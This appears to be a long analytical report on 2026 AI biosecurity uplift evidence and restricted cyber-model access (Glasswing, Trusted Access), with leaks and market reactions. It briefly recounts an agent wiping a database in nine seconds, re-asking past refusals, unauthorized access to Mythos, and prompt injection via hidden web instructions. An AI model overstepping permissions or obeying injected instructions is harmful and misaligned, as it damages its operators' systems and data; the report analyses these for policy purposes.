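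The design tests were much harder for GPT-5.5. In one, it had to identify which of five similar proteins attached to its target, when standard prediction software had rated all five as promising. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI would have been concerned by a success rate of 50%, because a step that usually fails can hold back a whole project, but it found that GPT-5.5 had "minimal capability". In the other test, GPT-5.5 fell well short of the target, which was to design DNA sequences that outperformed those from a simple, free program at least 80% of the time.

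### Why did OpenAI still rate the model High?

OpenAI's High rating in biology concerns help for novices with known threats, and its Critical rating mostly concerns new threats. OpenAI uses the troubleshooting tests to judge High and the design tests to judge Critical. Weak design results are therefore a reason not to rate a model Critical, but they don't count against a High rating.

OpenAI gave little explanation for treating GPT-5.5 as High, noting that it had done the same with GPT-5.4. It explained its reasoning more fully for GPT-5.6. The company assumes that a novice's main difficulty is learning to work in a laboratory, so it looks for models that are good at troubleshooting. The GPT-5.6 models passed three of the four troubleshooting tests, and OpenAI rated them High as a precaution. It later did the same for Astra.

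The rating thus depends on the hypothesis that a model good at answering written questions about laboratory problems will also help a novice solve those problems. This is plausible, but the company's tests don't check it.

Two outside testers reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One of them, SecureBio, had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The later version beat essentially every human expert on SecureBio's four tests of knowledge, although many of the experts had answered only some of the questions. Results were less clear when the model had to work as an agent. It did well on three tasks that combined biology with programming, but other released models had done as well or better. It refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them.

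Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking to the models. In one case, a model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study nobody had published yet. The models generally left practical detail out of dangerous answers but discussed the ideas behind them. SecureBio thought this would make the models less useful to novices, but might leave experts with useful guidance on what to try.

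CAISI asked whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, CAISI found no sign that GPT-5.5 was broadly more helpful than a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests.

Both findings can be true because they use different comparisons. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with people, while CAISI compared it with a model that OpenAI had released eight months earlier and already rated High. CAISI's result suggests that GPT-5.5 added little to whatever danger already existed. That is not a reason to lower the rating, because OpenAI measures risk against the tools available in 2021. But it does weaken the argument that the models of spring 2026 were a sudden biological threat. OpenAI published only a short summary of CAISI's result.

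### Do high test scores mean real uplift?

Trials with people are a more direct way to find out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares the main trials, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another from November 2026.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers | At most mild uplift, not statistically significant |
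| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | A trend in favour of AI, but too few people to be sure |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory, for eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
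| Reflection, 2026 | A small group | A written plan, in five hours | Not statistically significant |

In its trial, the AI company Reflection compared its own model with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. Reflection was therefore testing whether releasing one more model would add to the danger, but the trial was too small to determine this.

Of the laboratory trials, only Hong and colleagues' was large enough to provide much evidence about uplift. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to learn to measure liquids precisely, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a stand-in virus and measure genetic material. They had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

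AI helped most with growing cells. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the others succeeded. That difference was statistically significant, but it was not the one the trial was designed to test. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, therefore describes a positive trend.

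The researchers had assumed that far more people would complete the core tasks, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their forecasts were lower, at 12% without AI and 27% with it, but still much too high. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

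People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI users may have lost confidence partly because they saw the models make mistakes.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, showed that those mistakes mattered. It re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the correct materials and only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

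But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked when they made their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, about twice the share based on the original figures. A good model should have been able to choose the right materials for them, since that requires only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

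This weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill stopped most participants, but it doesn't show that novices with a 2026 model would succeed. The people who chose correctly may have been more able in general, so nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. More than half of those who chose correctly still failed, and the task was only one of several.

The trial on computer tasks points to a different weakness in the users, because novices using the models often did worse than the models alone. Those novices still beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. A more independent agent might close the gap between the novices and the models on computer tasks, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

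### The case that the danger is close

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues for separating routine laboratory techniques, which a person can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, from the judgement needed to diagnose a failure nobody has described, which takes years to develop. According to the paper, the simplest route to causing harm requires only routine techniques. About 131,500 people received degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

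Hong and colleagues' results partly support them. The researchers expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Five people finished the core tasks using only the internet. If a few weeks of practice can achieve this, inexperience is not a very strong barrier, and AI may not need to add much to overcome it.

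Small improvements can also compound. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, which gives about a 3% chance of completing all five. If AI raises the chance for each step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 8%. A modest average benefit therefore isn't necessarily reassuring, and a trial that measured only one step might find nothing statistically significant.

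Models have also improved since summer 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Sol a score of 68% on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, but SecureBio reported 53% for a pre-release version in April, so differences in versions or set-up may account for some of the apparent progress between tests. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested.

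The scores matter less than the assessment by SecureBio's scientists that Sol gave experts "meaningful" uplift on dual-use tasks, though people still had to make up for its poor judgement. Experts need much less help than novices. OpenAI had earlier worked with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio to test whether GPT-5 could improve a standard laboratory method. Over several rounds, the model proposed changes and analysed the results, and the method became 79 times as efficient. The experiment was harmless and tested a single method, but it is direct evidence that a model can help skilled users in a real laboratory.

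The people in reports of misuse aren't necessarily amateurs either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for research that worried the company. Anthropic blocked them. The scientists didn't necessarily want a weapon, since legitimate research can look much the same.

Safeguards only partly reduce the risk. In the computer trial, nearly 90% of participants said they had no meaningful difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, according to Scale AI, which ran the trial with SecureBio. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Sol answered 99% of harmless requests, so its safeguards rarely hindered legitimate users.

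### The case that materials and practical skill still dominate

Sceptics can reply that the large trial made the work much easier than it would be for a criminal. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials. They also simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so nobody had to do a whole project from beginning to end. Even so, only about 6% of people finished. Someone acting alone would also have to get equipment and materials without attracting attention, and then turn a laboratory success into something that could hurt many people. A chatbot can give advice on all of this but can't supply the laboratory, equipment or materials.

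On this view, knowledge tests are a poor guide because knowledge was never what people lacked most. The models in the trial had already outscored most experts on written tests, yet the people using them still struggled. Those users' preference for YouTube makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in seeing and copying what a skilled person does. OpenAI wrote in its June 2025 warning that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

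The historical record also supports the sceptics' view. Biological agents account for 0.02% of terrorist attacks, according to research cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. In the best-known American case, the letters that killed five people in 2001, he identifies the sender as a microbiologist who needed no help with the science and had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory, where biological agents were available. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, notes that quite a few scientists think existing protections are enough.

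An attacker who relied on AI would also leave a trail. OpenAI concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, according to *Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. A company doesn't have to catch every bad request if it can recognise the pattern over time.

That last argument holds for models that a company hosts and monitors, but not for a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. The historical argument is also limited, because biological attacks may have been rare only because few people could carry one out. If so, their past rarity is a poor guide to the risk if more people can. The 2001 case is only partly reassuring, since it suggests that the most dangerous user may be someone who already has training and access.

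Jia and colleagues would add that the sceptics' best trial is out of date. This is probably the most important weakness in the sceptics' case, because none of the laboratory trials in the table used a 2026 model. But those who expect a large effect have been wrong before. The 2025 forecasters knew how well models did on biology tests when they predicted that AI would more than double the share of people who finished.

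The evidence is fairly convincing that current models can help trained biologists with planning, analysis and some laboratory methods, but nobody has measured that help under conditions comparable to the large trial, which included only novices. It is much less certain whether the models can take a novice all the way to a dangerous result. Neither GPT-5.5's scores nor the results from Hong and colleagues settle that question. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help more than another set of test questions. Reflection wrote in November that it had begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

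### What remedies did the companies seek?

In its June 2026 action plan, OpenAI promised to give vetted government scientists, national laboratories, universities and companies access to its more capable biology tools for biodefence work. These included GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research introduced in April, and a biodefence programme built around it from May. The other four parts of the plan are about developing treatments and vaccines faster, warning of outbreaks earlier, improving diagnosis and response, and measuring both the risks and the benefits.

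Some of this could be useful even if no one ever uses AI to make a weapon, because natural outbreaks call for the same tests and treatments. OpenAI also ruled out using the programme for research that makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible. But the plan contains few commitments that an outsider could check. It sets no deadlines or budget, and leaves governments to pay for much of the validation and manufacturing. It also gives OpenAI new users for its products. The company wrote that "biology is physical", but it only briefly mentioned checks on orders of synthetic DNA, the physical barrier that governments can most easily strengthen.

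In their letter to Congress the same month, Altman, Amodei and Suleyman asked for a law requiring those checks. Laboratories often buy DNA and RNA from companies that make them to order. Many of these companies already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, but they do so voluntarily, and a customer whom one company turns away can try another that doesn't check.

The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, both think tanks, organised the letter. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that DNA manufacturers, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed it. The manufacturers may have had a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one, because a legal requirement would impose the same costs on competitors that skip the checks.

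People who disagree about AI can still support screening. It makes materials harder to get, which is useful if materials are already the main barrier and more important if AI is weakening the others. But screening isn't enough by itself. SecureBio found that a version of Sol without refusals could often get past one commercial screening system in a test, although the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task. A law requiring screening would therefore also have to ensure that it stays up to date.

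Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had already introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026. It would make sellers screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". But the bill was moving slowly when the letter came out in June, and on September 10 Gounder wrote that there were still no legal guardrails against this kind of misuse.

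## Who was given the most capable models, and did restricting them help?

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that their spring models could help attackers as well as defenders, but restricted them differently. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and chose who could use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone with safeguards, then relaxed those safeguards for people who could show they did legitimate security work.

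### How Project Glasswing worked

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic in launching Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave Mythos to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

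Partners could use Mythos for defensive work, such as searching their own code and open-source software for flaws or running penetration tests. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

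On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, for a total of roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, including power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported participants.

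In August, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos, to scan their code and suggest patches, but they couldn't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a criminal who receives only a list of patches can't ask for an exploit.

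In October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing members to the highest. Individuals can apply only for the lowest. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's work, identity and security controls, and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new organisation for the highest level together with the US government, so a foreign water company's access may depend partly on US officials.

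### How OpenAI vets defenders

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to those who went through further checks. This version refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software, the form in which most programs reach users, without the source code.

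GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7 as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differ. When a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. It still refuses to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber will do so for users who have permission to test the site.

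Trusted Access still blocks requests to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who took over a defender's account would get the same privileges.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The public therefore already had most of its abilities through GPT-5.5, and OpenAI was relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. An attacker who jailbroke GPT-5.5 could get much of what a vetted defender had. Anthropic depended less on refusals and more on controlling who could log in, because nobody outside Glasswing was supposed to be able to use Mythos Preview.

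### The arguments for and against a head start

The basic argument for giving defenders early access to a model is that they can find and fix flaws before attackers know about them. Mozilla's experience supports this. The company fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, after getting access to Mythos, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

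Restricting access has an obvious drawback, which is that it leaves out most defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. Some partners make software that millions of others use, so the benefits reached far beyond the partners themselves, but Microsoft can't repair a program that a small hospital commissioned for itself. OpenAI also objected to the principle, writing in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

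Supporters of open release go further and want companies to publish their models' weights, so that every defender can download the models and use them to find and repair flaws. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges several benefits of open-weight models. A hospital could run one on its own machines without sending its code to anyone, and adapt it to its own systems. No company could take the model away. Losing access became a more practical concern in June, when US export controls temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's newest models.

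Attackers get the same benefits, though, and nobody can monitor or suspend them. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. UK AISI had similar results. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

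Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly security fixes reach users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could take advantage of this delay. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla sends the update to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. In one case, an attacker could take files from a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but that is little help if a model can work out the flaw from the fix itself.

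This result complicates both sides' arguments. Giving every defender a model doesn't protect users who are still waiting for an update. Giving Glasswing partners a head start has the same weakness, because their fixes also have to reach users.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued earlier in the autumn that restriction mattered little. He said the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. By October 30, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

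More fundamentally, his comparison doesn't account for the almost five months that Glasswing partners and others had spent fixing flaws before GLM-5.3 was available to download. A quiet September can't show what would have happened if attackers had received a similar model in April, before most of that work. jyn, a developer alarmed by how cheaply anyone can now automate attacks, credits Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme with doing "a lot of good" before open-weight models caught up.

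### Did the restrictions hold?

The limits on Mythos failed almost at once. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they found the model by guessing where it was located online.

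Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group of unauthorized users had accessed Mythos through a contractor's systems, and that it had no evidence its own systems were affected. The group used the model regularly but not for hacking, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Arab News (*Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Tech Brew (2026) questioned how well the limited release worked, contrasting the group's access with CISA's reported lack of access at the time.

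As far as anyone has reported, the intruders used the model but did not copy its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off their access, which it could not have done with a stolen copy. But they apparently had access for two weeks. If hobbyists could get in by guessing, a more skilled intelligence service might have done so too, without telling journalists. Each new partner or contractor also adds another place where access can leak, so fixing the complaint that Glasswing was too small could worsen the complaint that it was insecure.

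The public got a version of the technology in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5. The two are essentially the same model with different safeguards. If someone asks Fable 5 about a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, the older, less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tested these safeguards itself and then invited outsiders to try to defeat them, according to SecurityWeek.

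At least 95% of sessions never triggered the switch. That figure covers all users, including people writing emails or planning holidays, so it is a poor measure of how often the switch affected security staff. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests, routine work such as responding to incidents and detecting attacks went to Opus 4.8. Defenders outside the programme therefore could not use the new model for much of their routine security work. Lee's tests were early and informal, but Anthropic also acknowledged in August that Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work.

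By autumn, both companies offered the public a model with safeguards and gave users they had vetted more permissive versions. Mythos also became cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic had planned to charge Glasswing partners for Mythos Preview.

### How much time does a restriction buy?

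Restricting one model delays attackers only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. Other companies' closed models may arrive sooner than open-weight ones, but their makers can still monitor users and block requests. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can use a similarly capable model without supervision.

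| Measure | Open-weight model | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, long attacks on cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Lee and Barry (2026) reported on October 16, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity index run by the research group Epoch AI. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some scores rely on only a few tests.

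Six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, no open-weight model had quite matched it on this index, which supports a head start of at least six months. But the length of the head start depends on the skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which mainly measures how well a model can find known flaws. Mythos had scored 83% in April, so an open-weight model caught up on this test in about four months, although the two companies may have run it differently. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models at writing exploits, the skill in which Mythos had been furthest ahead.

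Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, also gave some defenders a head start. On August 14 it delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but probably too short for the many organisations that install patches less than once a month.

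The gap may also be shrinking. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its newer estimate is shorter, but it warned that this estimate does not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap in general ability at 93 days on December 3, about half of Epoch's figure for cybersecurity.

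Few defenders got the full six months. An organisation that joined Glasswing in June had about 12 weeks before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3, and one that first got Mythos in October had no head start over that model. Members that joined late still got a better tool than any that attackers could download.

### What would show whether the time was well used?

By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That number doesn't show how many attacks the work prevented, because attackers might never have found some of the flaws.

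A better record would show, for each serious flaw, when a partner found it, when the software's makers released a patch, when most users had installed the patch, and when anyone first exploited the flaw. The head start clearly helped if most users had installed the patch before a downloadable model could find the flaw. If the patch came out but few people installed it, the head start may have helped attackers, as the Firefox experiment suggests.

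Researchers could also run GLM-5.3 on the April versions of important programs. If it found many of the flaws that Glasswing partners have since fixed, those fixes probably removed flaws that attackers would soon have found. If it mostly found different ones, the partners' work would have been less protective than the totals suggest.

Glasswing's first members had access eight weeks before those who joined in June, so researchers could also compare how often attackers exploited new flaws in the two groups' software during the autumn. They would have to adjust for the first group being smaller and its members probably being more attractive targets. They would also need Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose how many vetted accounts they had suspended for misuse and how many outsiders had gained access.

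## How did the cybersecurity industry react?

Investors reacted first, selling cybersecurity stocks on March 27, 2026, the day after Fortune reported the leak of Anthropic's draft. Shares in Tenable, which sells software for finding security flaws, fell 9%. Okta and Netskope fell more than 7%, and CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and SentinelOne fell about 6% each, according to MEXC's *Morgan Stanley’s Top Cybersecurity Picks* (2026). The iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many security companies, fell 4.5%.

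The leak probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The broader market also dropped that day because of geopolitical uncertainty (StockStory, 2026), although *Cybersecurity Stocks Take a Hit* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks and Okta fell further than the market. Security shares were already volatile; Tenable's had moved more than 5% on 13 occasions in a year. In February, shares in many of the same companies had fallen after Anthropic introduced an experimental tool that scans code for flaws, according to *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (B2B News, 2026).

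Investors feared that AI would become so good at security work that customers would buy less of everything else. Analysts at the bank Berenberg doubted that the leak had revealed much that was new. They noted that Claude could already help developers find and fix flaws while writing code, which is only one part of the security business, according to ShareCompare (2026). Okta, for example, manages logins, and a better tool for finding flaws doesn't replace that. Analysts at Stephens, an investment bank, thought the effect might be the opposite of what investors feared, because a model like Mythos could increase the number of threats and so the need for protection. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported their note on the day the stocks fell.

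Shares fell again after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. CrowdStrike lost 7% on April 9, and the internet company Cloudflare lost more than 13% the next day. The sector then recovered so quickly that in May two security funds were heading for their best month ever, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Company | February fall | March 27 fall | Gain from May 1 to 21 |
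|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Nearly 10% | About 6% | 46% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 3% | About 6% | 38% |
| Zscaler | Nearly 10% | About 6% | 33% |
| SentinelOne | Over 4% | 6% | 27% |
| Tenable | 12% | 9% | 22% |
| Okta | Over 6% | Over 7% | 21% |

The recovery in cybersecurity stocks lasted into November. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracked 13 large security companies from the start of the year. As a group, they were down 25.6% at their low point in April. By November 2, they had more than doubled from that low and were up 64.4% for the year, compared with 10.0% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributed 47.4 of the 64.4 percentage points.

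Privette thinks investors had misread the technology. Finding a flaw is now arguably the easiest part, but a company still has to approve the fix, install it and check that it worked. AI companies also created demand by publicising how many flaws they could find and by helping people write more software that needed protection. This explanation is plausible, but Privette cautions that the timing of announcements and price changes doesn't prove that one caused the other.

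The companies' results point to other causes as well. Fortinet, whose shares rose most in May, raised its forecast for the year because of demand from new AI data centres, which would have needed security equipment even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. In November, on the day it announced an agreement to buy Zscaler, CrowdStrike reported that its net new recurring revenue had grown 58% from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the growth to customers buying more of their security products from one supplier.

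By September, investors were treating warnings from the AI companies as a reason to buy security stocks. *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom* (Castellano, 2026) reports that security shares surged when Anthropic and OpenAI warned about agents acting outside their boundaries. The surge does not show that customers became safer, since security companies can do very well when attacks get worse.

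### What did security chiefs fear?

The Axios column that revealed Anthropic's private warnings cited a poll by the security news site Dark Reading, but the poll was much narrower than Axios's description of it. Axios wrote that 48% of cybersecurity professionals ranked agentic AI as the top "attack vector" (means of attack) for 2026, "above deepfakes, above everything else".

Dark Reading asked its readers in January which of four things was most likely to happen in 2026. SecureAuth's *2026* (2026) gives the full result:

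| Prediction | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Attacks involving agentic AI | 48% |
| Deepfake threats | 29% |
| Company boards making cyber risk a priority | 13% |
| Adoption of logins without passwords | 10% |

Only two of the poll's four options were threats. Readers couldn't choose ransomware, stolen passwords or ordinary phishing, so "everything else" consisted of deepfakes and two predictions about how companies would behave. Dark Reading took the options from the predictions that experts had most often sent its reporters in December, according to OODA Loop's *2026* (2026). SecureAuth, OODA Loop and the security company Kiteworks published accounts of the poll, but none of them gave the number of voters.

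The poll also leaves unclear whether voters were thinking of attacks by agents or attacks on them. Axios used the figure in an article about models that hack, while SecureAuth, which sells login and access controls, took it to mean that agents would become the main targets. The poll can show that the readers who chose to vote were already thinking about agents two months before the Mythos leak, but it can't rank agents against threats missing from the list or measure how often any attack happens.

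Larger surveys with stated samples show more ordinary concerns. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) covers more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries. Darktrace's *The Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that, when asked about AI-powered attacks, 50% were worried about phishing messages tailored to the recipient and 45% about automated searches for flaws and the combining of exploits. The second concern is much closer to what Anthropic had warned about.

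In a Bitdefender survey of more than 1,200 professionals, 55.9% named malware that rewrites itself with AI as a top threat. The incidents respondents reported from the previous year were more familiar, with about 42% experiencing a cloud breach, 36% business email fraud and 26% ransomware, according to SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026). AI may have played a part in some of those incidents, since 59% also reported AI-driven attempts to trick their staff. In a Proofpoint survey, 79% of security chiefs called human risk their biggest weakness, while 78% saw generative AI as a risk (The Hacker News' *The Sixth Voice of the CISO Data Shows Cyber Risk Has Moved* (2026)).

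Darktrace, Bitdefender and Proofpoint all sell protection against the threats they asked about in their surveys. Their percentages can't be compared directly because each company offered a different list of answers.

### Shadow AI

"Shadow AI" means employees using AI tools that their company's security team hasn't approved and may not know about. Kiteworks' *Agentic AI* gives the example of a marketing team that adopts an agent to write reports on its campaigns. The agent needs access to customer records, the email system, stored data and the team's advertising accounts, so anyone who takes over the agent gets access to all four. An attacker might not need to steal a password, because hidden instructions in a web page or email can sometimes mislead an agent that reads them.

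Agents can also do damage without an attacker. SecureAuth describes one that wiped a database in nine seconds, using login details with unrestricted permissions. It also cites a breach at the web company Vercel, in which attackers exploited an AI tool's existing access. Neither example shows that the tool was unapproved, so they are better evidence about excessive permissions than about shadow AI.

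Nearly half of the professionals in the Bitdefender survey lacked full visibility into unapproved AI tools and personal accounts used for work. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, reported in July that the security company Sophos considered AI tools businesses' fastest-growing source of new exposure. According to Benzinga, Palo Alto Networks has counted about 82 machine identities (accounts that programs or agents use to log in) for every human employee. The ratio covers all kinds of machines, so it doesn't show how many agents companies run, although it is often quoted in discussions of agents. Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, reported a warning in September that machine identities were outgrowing the systems companies use to track them.

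Shadow AI and Mythos need different remedies, although Axios presented them as parts of the same danger. Mythos was alarming because it could find and exploit flaws nobody knew about. With shadow AI, employees create the vulnerability themselves, and an attacker may not need an advanced model to exploit it, so keeping Mythos away from criminals would not have reduced that risk. Axios's technology team considered unsupervised agents the biggest threat to the company at the time and was building a "playpen" where staff could experiment with agents safely.

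### Was this a break with the past?

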